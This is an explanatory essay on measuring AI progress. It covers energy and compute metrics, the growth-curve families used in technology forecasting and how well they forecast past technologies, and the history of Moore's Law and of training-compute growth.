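# Measuring AI progress across different techniques: growth curves, the Kardashev scale and efficiency metrics

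## What a measure of AI progress has to do

Artificial intelligence has no natural unit of progress. The field includes programs that search through chess moves, models that write text, networks that solve one kind of puzzle, and chips that imitate nerve cells. These systems do different tasks in different ways, so people who want to track the whole field have borrowed measures from elsewhere. Some fit growth curves like Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Others adapt the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use, or measure efficiency by dividing what a system achieves by what it consumes.

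AI systems differ enormously in how much energy they use. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy that one AI task takes. Sorting a piece of text into a category takes about 0.0023 watt-hours, while one job for a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs code over many steps) takes about 150 watt-hours, some 65,000 times as much. A curve or scale that suits tasks at one end of that range may be useless for tasks at the other.

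### Inputs, outputs and ratios

An input measure counts what goes into a system, such as computation, energy, money, data and human labour. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) lists data and human labour among the inputs that people usually overlook. An output measure records what the system can do, such as the share of exam questions it gets right or its chess rating. A ratio divides one by the other.

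Inputs alone can mislead, because a company that doubles its electricity use and gets the same answers has become less efficient. Outputs alone don't show the resources used. A ratio of the two accounts for both, but it can also mislead. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) gives figures for a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, working on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils. With a budget of 2,048 tokens (fragments of words) per problem, the model gets 3% of the problems right and uses about 89 joules on each. With roughly twice the tokens, it gets 14% right and uses about 299 joules. The energy figures are calculated from a formula, not measured. Accuracy per kilojoule rises from 33.7 to 46.8 percentage points, and the energy per correct answer falls from about 3,000 joules to about 2,100, even though the energy used per problem more than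 triples.

The model became 39% more efficient but still fails six problems out of seven. A ratio doesn't show the two numbers used to calculate it, so a system that gets almost nothing right can have the best ratio if it uses almost no energy. Ratios are therefore most useful for comparing systems that meet the same performance threshold. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares models that anyone can download and that score above 80% on AIME. Their energy use per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours, a 33-fold difference, depending on the model and the hardware.

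### FLOP, watts and joules

Calculation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Most of the calculation in a neural network is multiplying an incoming value by a stored number (a parameter, or weight) and adding the product to a running total, which takes two FLOP. A FLOP count measures the amount of calculation, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. People often confuse the two because the abbreviations look alike.

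Developers use training compute once, to build a model, while the model uses inference compute each time someone runs it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues make the same distinction for costs in general. If a system costs C to build and c for each of n uses, the average cost per use is C/n + c, and C/n approaches zero as n grows. In their example of speech recognition, early systems needed hours of adjustment for every new user, while later ones cost more to build but worked for everybody. An enormous training run for a model that a billion people use can therefore cost less per answer than a modest run for a system that only ever does a few hundred tasks.

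Energy is an amount, measured in joules, and power is the rate at which energy is used, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second, so a one-watt device uses 3,600 joules, or one watt-hour, in an hour. Confusing energy with power can change a comparison by a factor of fifty. In *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2*, Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke (2026) ran the same image-reconstruction problem on Intel's spiking chip Loihi 2 and on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI. In one setting, Loihi 2 took 5.5 seconds and used 3.5 joules, while the GPU took 0.1 seconds and used 15 joules. Dividing joules by seconds gives a power draw of roughly 0.6 watts for Loihi 2 and 150 watts for the GPU. Loihi 2 therefore had an advantage of about 240 to 1 in power, but only a little over 4 to 1 in energy for the finished job. (In other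 settings of the same experiment, the energy advantage reached 88 to 1.) Both figures leave out the power that the machines draw while idle, which Loihi 2 would draw for 55 times as long as the GPU.

Power is the right quantity for questions about electricity supply. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each use 24 watt-hours of AI a day, the average draw is one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. On his figures, 24 watt-hours is enough for about 70 short chat answers at 0.34 watt-hours each, or five answers from a reasoning model at 4.7 each. The reasoning figure is shaky, since nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modelling study. In a data centre with a fixed power supply, getting more answers per second from each watt also means using less energy per answer. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because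 work per second divided by joules per second is work per joule.

### Five systems to try the measures on

A chess program such as Stockfish uses its compute to search. It plays out possible moves and replies, scores the positions at the end of each line, and works back to the best move. Stockfish 8 examined roughly 10 to 100 million positions a second on a personal computer, according to *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020). Up to version 11, Stockfish scored positions using hand-coded rules about the pieces and their placement. Version 12 added a small, four-layer neural network designed for ordinary processors. According to *Chess AI* (2021), the network runs at about half the speed of the old rules but makes up for it with better scoring. The older versions had no neural network to train, and the compute they use depends on how long the user lets them search.

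A large language model that answers immediately uses compute differently. It first needs a very large training run. It then generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must both fetch parameters from memory and do the arithmetic. Chung and colleagues measured the energy use of one such model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 32B. In ordinary conversation, its replies averaged 627 tokens and used 95 joules each.

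The same model can also reason at length before it answers. On graduate-level science questions, Chung and colleagues measured 7,035 tokens and 2,192 joules per response, 23 times as much energy as for small talk. The responses had 11 times as many tokens, which explains only part of the increase. Each token also took about twice the energy, because long texts fill the chip's memory and limited it to 128 requests at once, down from 512. The questions were harder than small talk, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the factor of 23, and the measurements covered only the GPU's energy use. Both modes use the same parameters, so a chart of training compute would put them at the same point.

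By contrast, the Tiny Recursive Model from *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) does one kind of puzzle and has 7 million parameters, less than a four-thousandth of Qwen's. Its best-known task is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Training it on these puzzles took about three days on four high-end GPUs. A second version solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus but none of a set of mazes, which gives an idea of how narrow such systems are.

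The network is small, but it uses more compute than its size suggests. It attempts 1,000 recoloured, rotated or shifted copies of each ARC puzzle and takes the most common answer. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that this vote raises accuracy from 29.25% to 40%, so the last eleven points require about a thousand times the inference compute of a single attempt. They also found that the network relies on a learned label for each puzzle, because accuracy fell to zero when they swapped in a blank or random label. A new puzzle has no learned label, so solving one probably requires some more training, which a figure for inference compute alone would leave out.

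The last system is the spiking chip, Loihi 2, which sends a message only when a neuron is active. An ordinary chip usually does the arithmetic for a neuron even when its value is zero. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* that a zero lets Loihi 2 skip both the multiplication and fetching the weights from memory. In the ideal case, if a fraction ρ of the values are zero, speed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), so three zeros in every four values would make the chip four times as fast. GPUs gain much less because they are designed for large, regular blocks of numbers.

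Richter and colleagues project up to 37 times the throughput of a small GPU running a comparable language model, at a sixteenth of the power. These are projections, which they build from measurements of a version without the extra zeros. Metered results are more modest and depend on the job. On one learning task, *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (*The SpiNNaker2 chip*, 2026)

 records an eightfold energy saving over an older Nvidia GPU for a rival chip of the same family, which was also much slower. Training can happen elsewhere, too: Kasenbacher and colleagues prepared the image filters for their test offline, and Loihi 2 did only the inference.

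### Four tests of a yardstick

A good unit means the same thing for every technique, but many familiar units don't meet this standard even within one game. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) matched chess programs for strength by varying how many positions each could examine. Leela, which relies on a large neural network, needed 400 positions per move, while Stockfish needed about 81,000 with its small network and about 4.1 million with hand-written scoring. The number of positions searched is therefore not a valid measure of effort across chess programs, let alone across AI techniques. Token counts work somewhat better as a proxy for energy use, but *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* found that ranking models by token count put 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order.

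Counts of operations have the same problem on spiking chips. In *NeuroBench*, Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues (2023) count operations both with and without those involving zeros, and warn that neither count corresponds directly to speed or energy use on a real device. Energy in joules can be compared across all hardware, provided that both measurements cover the same equipment. For example, Bahi reports that Google's figure for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant is 0.24 watt-hours, or 0.10 if one counts only the chips actively working on the prompt.

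A measure of AI progress also needs room above the best current system. A test with a maximum score of 100% stops registering improvement once systems get close to it. Researchers then move to a harder test, which makes progress difficult to follow over long periods, as *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) notes. Chess ratings avoid this problem because the Elo scale, which predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings, has no maximum. *PAWN* (2026) gives a rating of 3692 for Stockfish 18 and an estimated 2747 for the original version, which would probably win none of 100 games against Stockfish 18.

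The measure should also track something people care about. Elo looks weak here, because few people need a chess program that already beats every human to gain another hundred points. Exam-style tests have a related difficulty with what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A score on "reasoning" questions is only as good as the link between those questions and reasoning. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 tests for language models, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they were testing or no definition at all. The scores still have some value, but anyone who presents a rising score as progress has to justify their claim about what is improving.

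Finally, past forecasts from the measure should have been accurate. A close fit to old data is weak evidence of this, since anyone can fit a curve to points they have already seen. The fair test is to fit the curve using only the data available at some earlier date, then compare it with what followed. Small errors grow quickly. If two curves agree today but one doubles every year and the other every six months, after three years the first will have grown 8-fold and the second 64-fold. A handful of early data points may not be enough to tell the two curves apart.

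### Describing, comparing and forecasting

Few measures pass all four tests, and how much a failure matters depends on what the measure is used for. One use is to describe how a single quantity has changed. Elo does this well for chess programs, and it doesn't matter that an Elo rating means nothing for a puzzle network. Another use is to compare unlike systems, which requires a shared unit. We can use joules to compare Loihi 2 with a GPU on the same image, because the task is fixed. But we can't use joules to judge whether using 95 joules for conversation is a better achievement than using 3.5 joules for image reconstruction.

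A measure used for forecasting need not be something anyone values for its own sake. The economist Susan Athey gave an example from education in a talk that Mishra and colleagues summarize. Researchers can't wait ten years to see what pupils earn, so they look for early measures that predict earnings. Training compute could be such a measure for AI, even though no user cares how many FLOP went into a model. But it would need a record of predicting progress accurately, and a record built on language models would be poor grounds for predicting the progress of chess search or spiking chips.

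## The main growth curves and how well they forecast technology

A growth curve is a formula for how a quantity changes with time or with cumulative production. Forecasters have long applied such curves to aircraft, solar panels, chemicals and hard disks. Those industries have decades of records for checking old forecasts, which AI mostly lacks. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extend past technology trends into the future and found that growth curves had remained popular over the previous decade.

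Most of the growth curves people draw belong to four families. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens to the growth rate, the percentage gain per year, as the quantity gets larger.

### Four families of curve

An exponential curve grows at a constant proportional rate, k. If A is the level of performance and t is time in years, A grows by kA per year, which gives A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is 0.69/k, so k = 0.35 means doubling about every two years, the pace in Moore's Law. For a falling cost, k is negative and the cost halves at regular intervals.

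The formula depends only on the date, so it doesn't explain why a technology would behave like this. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, propose that inventors make new ideas by combining old ones, so a larger stock of ideas produces more new ones. If every ten ideas lead to one more each year, the stock grows by 10% a year whatever its size. In their model, the possible combinations would eventually run out, and growth continues only because science keeps supplying new basic ideas.

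The experience curve, or Wright's law, relates cost to cumulative production instead of to the date. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 from his study of aeroplane manufacture. The formula is cost = Bx^(−w), where x is the total number of units made so far and B and w are constants. Each time x doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−w). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates w at 0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling of cumulative production goes with a 23% fall in cost.

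People usually explain this as learning by doing, in which workers and engineers get better at making a product as they make more of it. Other explanations fit the same formula. Larger factories may produce each unit more cheaply, or firms that expect to sell more may spend more on research. Causation may also run the other way, because a product that gets cheaper sells more.

A logistic curve has a ceiling, M. Its growth rate starts near k and falls linearly as A approaches M, so A grows by kA(1 − A/M) per year. The equation for the curve is A = M/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the date at which A reaches half the ceiling. The curve is symmetrical about that date. Growth slows because of a limit that hardly matters at first and dominates later, such as overcrowding in an animal population or a shortage of people who haven't yet bought the product.

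That last case causes confusion, because the number of people using a technology often follows an S-curve while its performance doesn't. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, treat the two separately and suggest that adoption takes off at about the time when a new technology overtakes the old one in performance, for example when sending music over the internet becomes cheaper than posting it on CDs. Their two cases, music and video, fit the idea but are too few to establish much. Likewise, an S-curve in the number of chatbot users would be little help in judging whether chatbots had stopped improving.

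The Gompertz curve also has a ceiling but isn't symmetrical. Its formula is A = M·e^(−be^(−ct)), with b and c constant, and its yearly growth is cA·ln(M/A), where ln is the natural logarithm. It grows fastest in absolute terms at 37% of its ceiling, compared with 50% for a logistic curve, and then approaches the ceiling slowly over a long period. Its percentage growth rate falls substantially from the beginning, whereas a logistic curve's stays almost constant for a long time.

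On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate of a quantity A rises as A rises. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the yearly growth in A as kA^r. When r is 1, growth is exponential, and when r is less than 1, it is slower than exponential. When r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, if r is 2 and the starting growth rate is 10% a year, then after t years A = A₀/(1 − 0.1t). A doubles by year 5, again by year 7.5 and again by year 8.75, and goes to infinity at year 10.

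Hyperbolic growth comes from feedback with increasing returns. The economist Michael Kremer found that, over the very long run, the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, and he modeled this growth as hyperbolic. Ord is interested in AI systems that do AI research, where a better system might speed up work on the next one.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, but the hyperbolic formula may still describe part of the path well, before some limit takes over. He also points out that because the doublings in a hyperbola take less and less time, a true hyperbola requires the time for each trip round the feedback loop (build a better system, then use it to build the next) to shrink towards zero. Growth can be faster than exponential without meeting this condition. If A grows by A·ln(A) per year, for example, it eventually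 overtakes every exponential but is still finite on every date. Evidence that growth is speeding up therefore doesn't show that it is hyperbolic.

### When the exponential and the experience curve coincide

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that Wright's law gives the same answer as the general form of Moore's Law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. Wright's law is cost = Bx^(−w), where x is cumulative production. If x = e^(rt), then cost = Be^(−wrt), which is an exponential fall at the rate w × r.

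Solar modules show how close the match can be. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, cumulative production grew at a rate r of 0.318, doubling about every 2.2 years. Multiplying r by w = 0.38 gives 0.121. They also measured the fall in cost directly against time and again got 0.121, a drop of about 11% a year.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that production grew at least roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 technologies it covered. Cumulative production grows much more steadily than yearly production, because one bad year makes little difference to a running total. For magnesium, the growth rate of yearly production varied three times as much from year to year as that of cumulative production. When cumulative production grows exponentially at a steady rate, it tracks time so closely that we can't tell from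 most historical data whether technologies improve with time or with production experience.

### Testing the curves on past data

Nagy and colleagues tested cost forecasts for their 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means fitting each curve only to data from before a chosen date. The technologies ranged from chemicals to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They compared six formulas: Moore's law, Wright's law, Goddard's law (which uses yearly instead of cumulative production), a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, and two formulas that combined simpler ones. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law slightly behind, especially at long range. Goddard's law did worse at short range. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fit the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison, because it had enough adjustable parameters to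 fit random variation in the early data.

Errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. On a logarithmic scale, the square root of the typical error rose by about 0.025 for each extra year. The study's forecast for solar electricity, made with data up to 2009, gave a range of 3 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020 and 0.4 to 11 cents for 2030. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom for 2030. These ranges show the expected size of the error, so the actual figure could easily fall outside them.

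Forecasting error differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, which is perhaps the most useful result for anyone choosing a curve.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large forecast errors should be. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Unlike deviations from an ordinary trend line, these shocks last. If a shortage makes solar modules 20% more expensive this year, a trend line implies that the price will return to its old path, while in a random walk next year's change starts from the higher price.

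This gives a simple formula for uncertainty. If s is the typical size of a yearly shock, the forecaster has observed m yearly changes, and the forecast looks h years ahead, then the expected squared error is

s² × (h + h²/m).

The h term comes from future shocks, and the h²/m term comes from estimating the drift from limited data. The second term grows with the square of the forecast horizon. For a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the bracket is 10 + 20, so two-thirds of the squared error comes from not knowing the true trend. With 33 yearly changes, the bracket is about 10 + 3, and that share falls to about 23%.

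Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on six years of data, for up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with h roughly in line with the formula, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they added one parameter to allow for this, the observed errors matched the predicted ones well. The match is less impressive because they chose the parameter to fit these same errors, but fitting 20 different horizons with one parameter is still some evidence for the method. At the longest horizons, progress was on the whole slightly slower than forecast.

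To forecast solar module prices, they used 33 yearly changes to estimate a drift of −0.10 a year and a typical shock of 0.15. That drift implies a fall in price of about 82% between 2013 and 2030. With the correction for runs of good and bad years, the formula gives a typical error of nearly a factor of three in either direction. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

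The selection of technologies is a weakness because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's complete record to decide whether it was improving. A forecaster with only the first six years of data wouldn't have known which 13 to leave out, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Farmer and Lafond also relied on whatever records were available, many of which cover chemicals and stop by 1972. The results are good evidence that technologies which improve over decades do so at a fairly steady rate, but weaker evidence that a new technology will be one of them.

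Lafond and colleagues then ran a similar test of Wright's law on 51 of the same technologies. The test used the actual future growth in production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Even so, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than the plain exponential, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to judge by. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them adds very little confidence in a forecast.

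### One curve for many techniques

Benson and Magee cite a study by Magee and others that found improvement rates from 3.1% to 65% a year across technological domains. Compounded yearly, a doubling takes about 23 years at the slowest rate and about 17 months at the fastest. After a decade, a technology improving at the slowest rate is about a third better, while one improving at the fastest rate has improved about 150-fold.

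The range may be wider still. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, give rates for 1,757 domains, from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 228.8% for a type of network software. They estimated these rates from how central each domain's patents are in the patent citation network, a method they had checked against performance data for 30 domains. Those are the 30 domains whose rates span 3% to 65%, so the check covered nothing close to 228.8%.

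The table gives examples from Farmer and Lafond's data, with logarithmic rates converted to percentages. The last column is the typical size of the yearly shock on a logarithmic scale, where 0.10 is about 10%.

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve | Typical yearly shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 14 months | 0.32 |
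| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 17 months | 0.24 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 7 years | 0.15 |
| Beer (Japan) | 18 | 3% | 23 years | 0.05 |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | 2% | 35 years | 0.08 |

Technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily. Across all 53, the typical shock was about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly improvement. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this, but it makes forecasts less certain for any fast-moving field with a short history. For a technology that improves at the same rate as transistors and has six years of data, the best forecast for ten years ahead is a 150-fold improvement. Using the average relation between speed and noise, the typical error is a factor of nine in either direction, before any correction for runs of good and bad years. Forecasts for many AI measures would be about this uncertain, if those measures behave like industrial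 costs at all.

Basnet and Magee attribute the differences in rate to how components interact. In a microchip, which only has to handle information, engineers can often improve one part without disturbing the others. In an engine or a power station, changing one part tends to affect the rest through heat, weight or vibration, so engineers can use fewer new ideas. The rate also depends on how a technology responds to changes in scale. Smaller transistors are faster, cheaper and use less power, and few technologies benefit from scaling in a similar way. AI techniques differ in both respects, so there is no reason to expect a chess program, a spiking chip and a language model to improve at the same rate.

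Averaging techniques together can also mislead, because the average can accelerate even when each technique improves at a constant rate. If two techniques start level, and one improves at 3.1% a year and the other at 65%, their average grows by 34% in the first year and by 64% in the tenth. It accelerates only because the faster technique makes up more and more of the total. Anyone who plotted only the average might fit a hyperbola to it, even though both techniques are growing exponentially.

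### Telling an S-curve from an exponential

Forecasters studying a rising curve usually want to know whether it is about to level off. The early data are of almost no help in predicting this, as a little algebra shows.

When t is well before t₀, the logistic curve A = M/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) is almost equal to the exponential Me^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic by the exponential gives 1/(1 + e^(k(t − t₀))), which equals 1 − A/M. So a logistic that has reached a fraction p of its ceiling M lies below the exponential by the same fraction p. At 10% of the ceiling, for example, the gap is 10%. The typical yearly shock to the price of solar modules is 15%, which would hide a gap of that size.

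Distinguishing a logistic curve from an exponential is even harder in practice, because nobody knows the matching exponential in advance. Forecasters have to fit one to the data, and the fit hides most of the logistic curve's slowdown. As a logistic curve rises from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, for example, the best-fitting exponential stays within about 1.3% of it.

The exponential and logistic forecasts nevertheless diverge quickly. Suppose a quantity has been doubling every year and has reached 10% of a ceiling that no one knows about. If it follows a logistic curve, it will grow 1.8-fold in the next year, compared with 2-fold on the exponential. After three years it will have grown 4.7-fold instead of 8-fold, and after ten years 9.9-fold instead of 1,024-fold. The same early data are compatible with a ceiling a thousand times higher, or with none. Fitting a logistic to them will still give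 an estimate of the ceiling, but that estimate will largely depend on noise.

A Gompertz curve is easier to rule out than a logistic curve because its growth rate falls earlier. Between 1% and 10% of the ceiling, a Gompertz curve's growth rate falls by half, while a logistic curve's falls by less than a tenth. A long stretch of steady exponential growth is therefore evidence against a Gompertz curve with a nearby ceiling, but almost no evidence for or against a logistic one.

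Hyperbolic growth is hard to detect early for the same reason. With a starting rate of 10% a year, the hyperbola described above is only 6% higher than the matching exponential after three years and 21% higher after five. After ten years it is infinite.

More data of the same kind won't settle the matter until the bend is already large. Knowing the ceiling from another source helps much more. The share of households that own a telephone can't exceed 100%, so there is no need to estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve for adoption. Accuracy on a test also has a known maximum, but that limit applies to the test and doesn't show that the systems taking it are near a limit. For a quantity with no known maximum, such as the length of task an AI system can complete, the ceiling of a fitted S-curve has to be estimated from the data or assumed.

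### How successive S-curves can add up to an exponential

Many writers on technology have described performance over time as an S-curve. Singh and colleagues argue that this shape comes mostly from looking at single products or companies. Those may level off, they say, while the best performance anyone has achieved with the technology keeps rising exponentially. They cite Rebecca Henderson's study of the optical equipment that prints circuits on chips, where an apparent flattening in performance didn't last.

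Techniques that all level off can together produce an exactly steady trend. Suppose a new technique takes off every five years, and each follows a logistic curve with the same k and a ceiling ten times as high as the one before. Five years after a technique reaches any stage, its successor reaches the same stage with ten times the performance. Total performance therefore multiplies by ten every five years, an average of 58% a year, and so does the record, the performance of the best technique at each date. Engineers call the curve that runs along the top of the individual S-curves an envelope.

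The slope of the envelope depends only on how often new techniques arrive and how much higher each ceiling is than the last, not on the growth rate k of the individual techniques. If each technique grew twice as fast in its early years, the envelope's steps would be easier to see, but its average slope would be the same. So we can't tell from a straight envelope how fast any technique is improving, how close the current one is to its ceiling, or whether the next will come on time.

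This makes it important to state what a trend covers. Singh and colleagues define a technological domain as a set of artifacts that perform one function using one body of knowledge, and they claim steady exponential growth for each domain separately. By that definition, tree search in chess and text generation by a language model belong to different domains, since they differ in both function and knowledge. A chart that combines them may well show a straight line, but the evidence for steady growth within domains doesn't show that the line will continue. A company deciding whether to invest in language models needs the curve for language models, while the envelope is more useful to someone who will switch to whatever technique is best at the time.

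### Forecasting without explaining

One reply to these objections, made by Farmer and Lafond, is that a forecast doesn't need an explanation. They write that each technology's costs rise and fall for reasons particular to its history, but their method ignores those reasons and still predicts the size of its own errors fairly well. Their results already include the errors from technologies whose trends changed suddenly. They also point out that experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. The experts made these errors despite having detailed knowledge of reactors that a trend line leaves out.

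I think this reply is right as far as it goes, and it goes further than many critics of trend lines allow.

Extrapolating a trend works for a forecaster who only observes it, as long as whatever drove the trend continues, but it fails once somebody changes the conditions.

Suppose yearly production of solar modules stayed at its current level. Cumulative production would take about three years to double, then about six years to double again, then about twelve. Wright's law and the exponential fitted the past equally well, but after twenty years Wright's law would give a cost a little under half of today's, about five times the 9% given by the exponential.

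The right choice depends on whether production causes costs to fall, and Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this. Wartime production offers a partial test, because governments ordered weapons for reasons that had little to do with their falling price. According to Singh and colleagues, a later study of American military production in the Second World War attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a trend that would have happened anyway. If AI followed the same pattern, progress would slow but not stop if spending on chips stopped growing, and a trend line fitted to the years of rising spending would overestimate later progress.

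## Moore's Law and the computing power behind AI

Training compute could rise without any growth in spending on AI chips if new chips did more work for the same money. This improvement in chips is usually called Moore's Law, a name that covers several trends with different speeds. Training compute has recently grown much faster than any of these trends, although people often cite Moore's Law as the reason for AI progress.

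### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). The paper considers how many components, such as transistors and resistors, a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but past a certain point so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for the trend to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

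According to the Computer History Museum, Moore drew his trend line through five data points from 1959 to 1964. Farmer and Lafond's error formula implies that a ten-year forecast from such a short record should be very uncertain, but Moore's was right to within about a factor of two. The most complex device of 1975, a memory chip, had about 32,000 components.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore revisited the trend. At one doubling a year, complexity should have grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, which he split into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had packed components 32 times more densely. Together these gave a factor of 640, leaving about 100 for "device and circuit cleverness", mostly ways of wasting less space. The newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, so he thought cleverness could add at most another factor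 of four. He therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

Moore correctly predicted the slowdown but got its timing wrong. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), he explained that he had delayed the predicted slowdown by five years because he knew his company, Intel, was developing larger memory chips. Alpha particles from the packaging turned out to corrupt the data in these chips, so they never went on sale as memories, and growth slowed immediately. His inside knowledge had therefore made the forecast worse. Splitting the trend into factors had improved it, and the same method works for training compute.

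### What the name covers now

Moore wrote that by 1995 people were using "Moore's Law" to refer to almost anything in the chip industry that forms a straight line on a logarithmic plot. For AI, the relevant trends are transistor density, chip speed, and computation per dollar.

The recent record is least clear for density. ASML's *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law* gives the industry's current doubling time as two years, but it dates from 2022, and ASML has an interest in the answer because it sells the machines that print patterns on chips. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) cites several authors who think Moore's Law has slowed, and its own data on the price of computation are consistent with that.

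Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of machine learning chips improved by 36% a year for calculations with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI. Number formats designed for AI made chips faster still.

Computation per dollar matters most to a company planning a training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models and chips, estimates that the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 improved by 49% a year on this measure, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the doubling time, for GPUs used in machine learning, was 2.07 years. Nvidia's GB300 chip, which went on sale in 2025, does about 37 times as much computation per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016, which is also an improvement of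 49% a year.

Progress within those three years was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. A given chip's performance per dollar hardly improves after launch. With the 2025 figure for Nvidia's H100 set at 1.00, the chip was at 0.80 in early 2023, and the whole gain came from a lower inflation-adjusted price. The GB300 launched at 2.30. Anyone who fitted a curve in mid-2024 might have concluded that progress had almost stopped.

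These figures use the top speeds on specification sheets, which real programs may not reach. They also depend on which price is used. Google's TPU v6e chip scores 5.88, two and a half times the GB300's score, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large profit margin. The figures also leave out running costs, as does Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which excludes electricity, cooling and infrastructure.

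### How the industry kept to the schedule

A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and designs at the same time, and these come from different companies. *International Technology Roadmaps* describes a series of workshops that about 20 planners from American chip companies held in 1987 and 1988. The early plans of the research consortium SEMATECH grew out of these workshops. The aim was to make American manufacturers competitive by the early 1990s. In 1994 the industry's trade association drew up a national roadmap that extended existing trends to 2010, and in 1999 the roadmap became international, according to Semiconductor Digest.

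With a shared schedule, toolmakers knew when to have their next machines ready, and a chip maker that fell behind could expect its rivals to be on time. The trade magazine Bits&Chips quotes Moore as agreeing that such a trend becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

The law's long record is therefore good evidence that an industry can keep to a demanding schedule if it is willing to pay for it, but weaker evidence that chips improve at a fixed rate whatever anyone does. Keeping up was expensive. Moore recalled that a piece of production equipment cost Intel about $12,000 in 1968, and in 1995 he expected the figure to reach $12 million within a couple of years. Mollick (2006) doubts that the law deserves its reputation as a stable measure, because Moore changed the doubling time from one year to two only a decade after proposing the law.

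### How fast training compute has grown

In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or about 11.5-fold a year. That rate didn't last. If it had continued from GPT-3, the largest language model of May 2020, the largest model of March 2023 would have used about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which came out that month, used 2 × 10²⁵, about a fourteenth as much.

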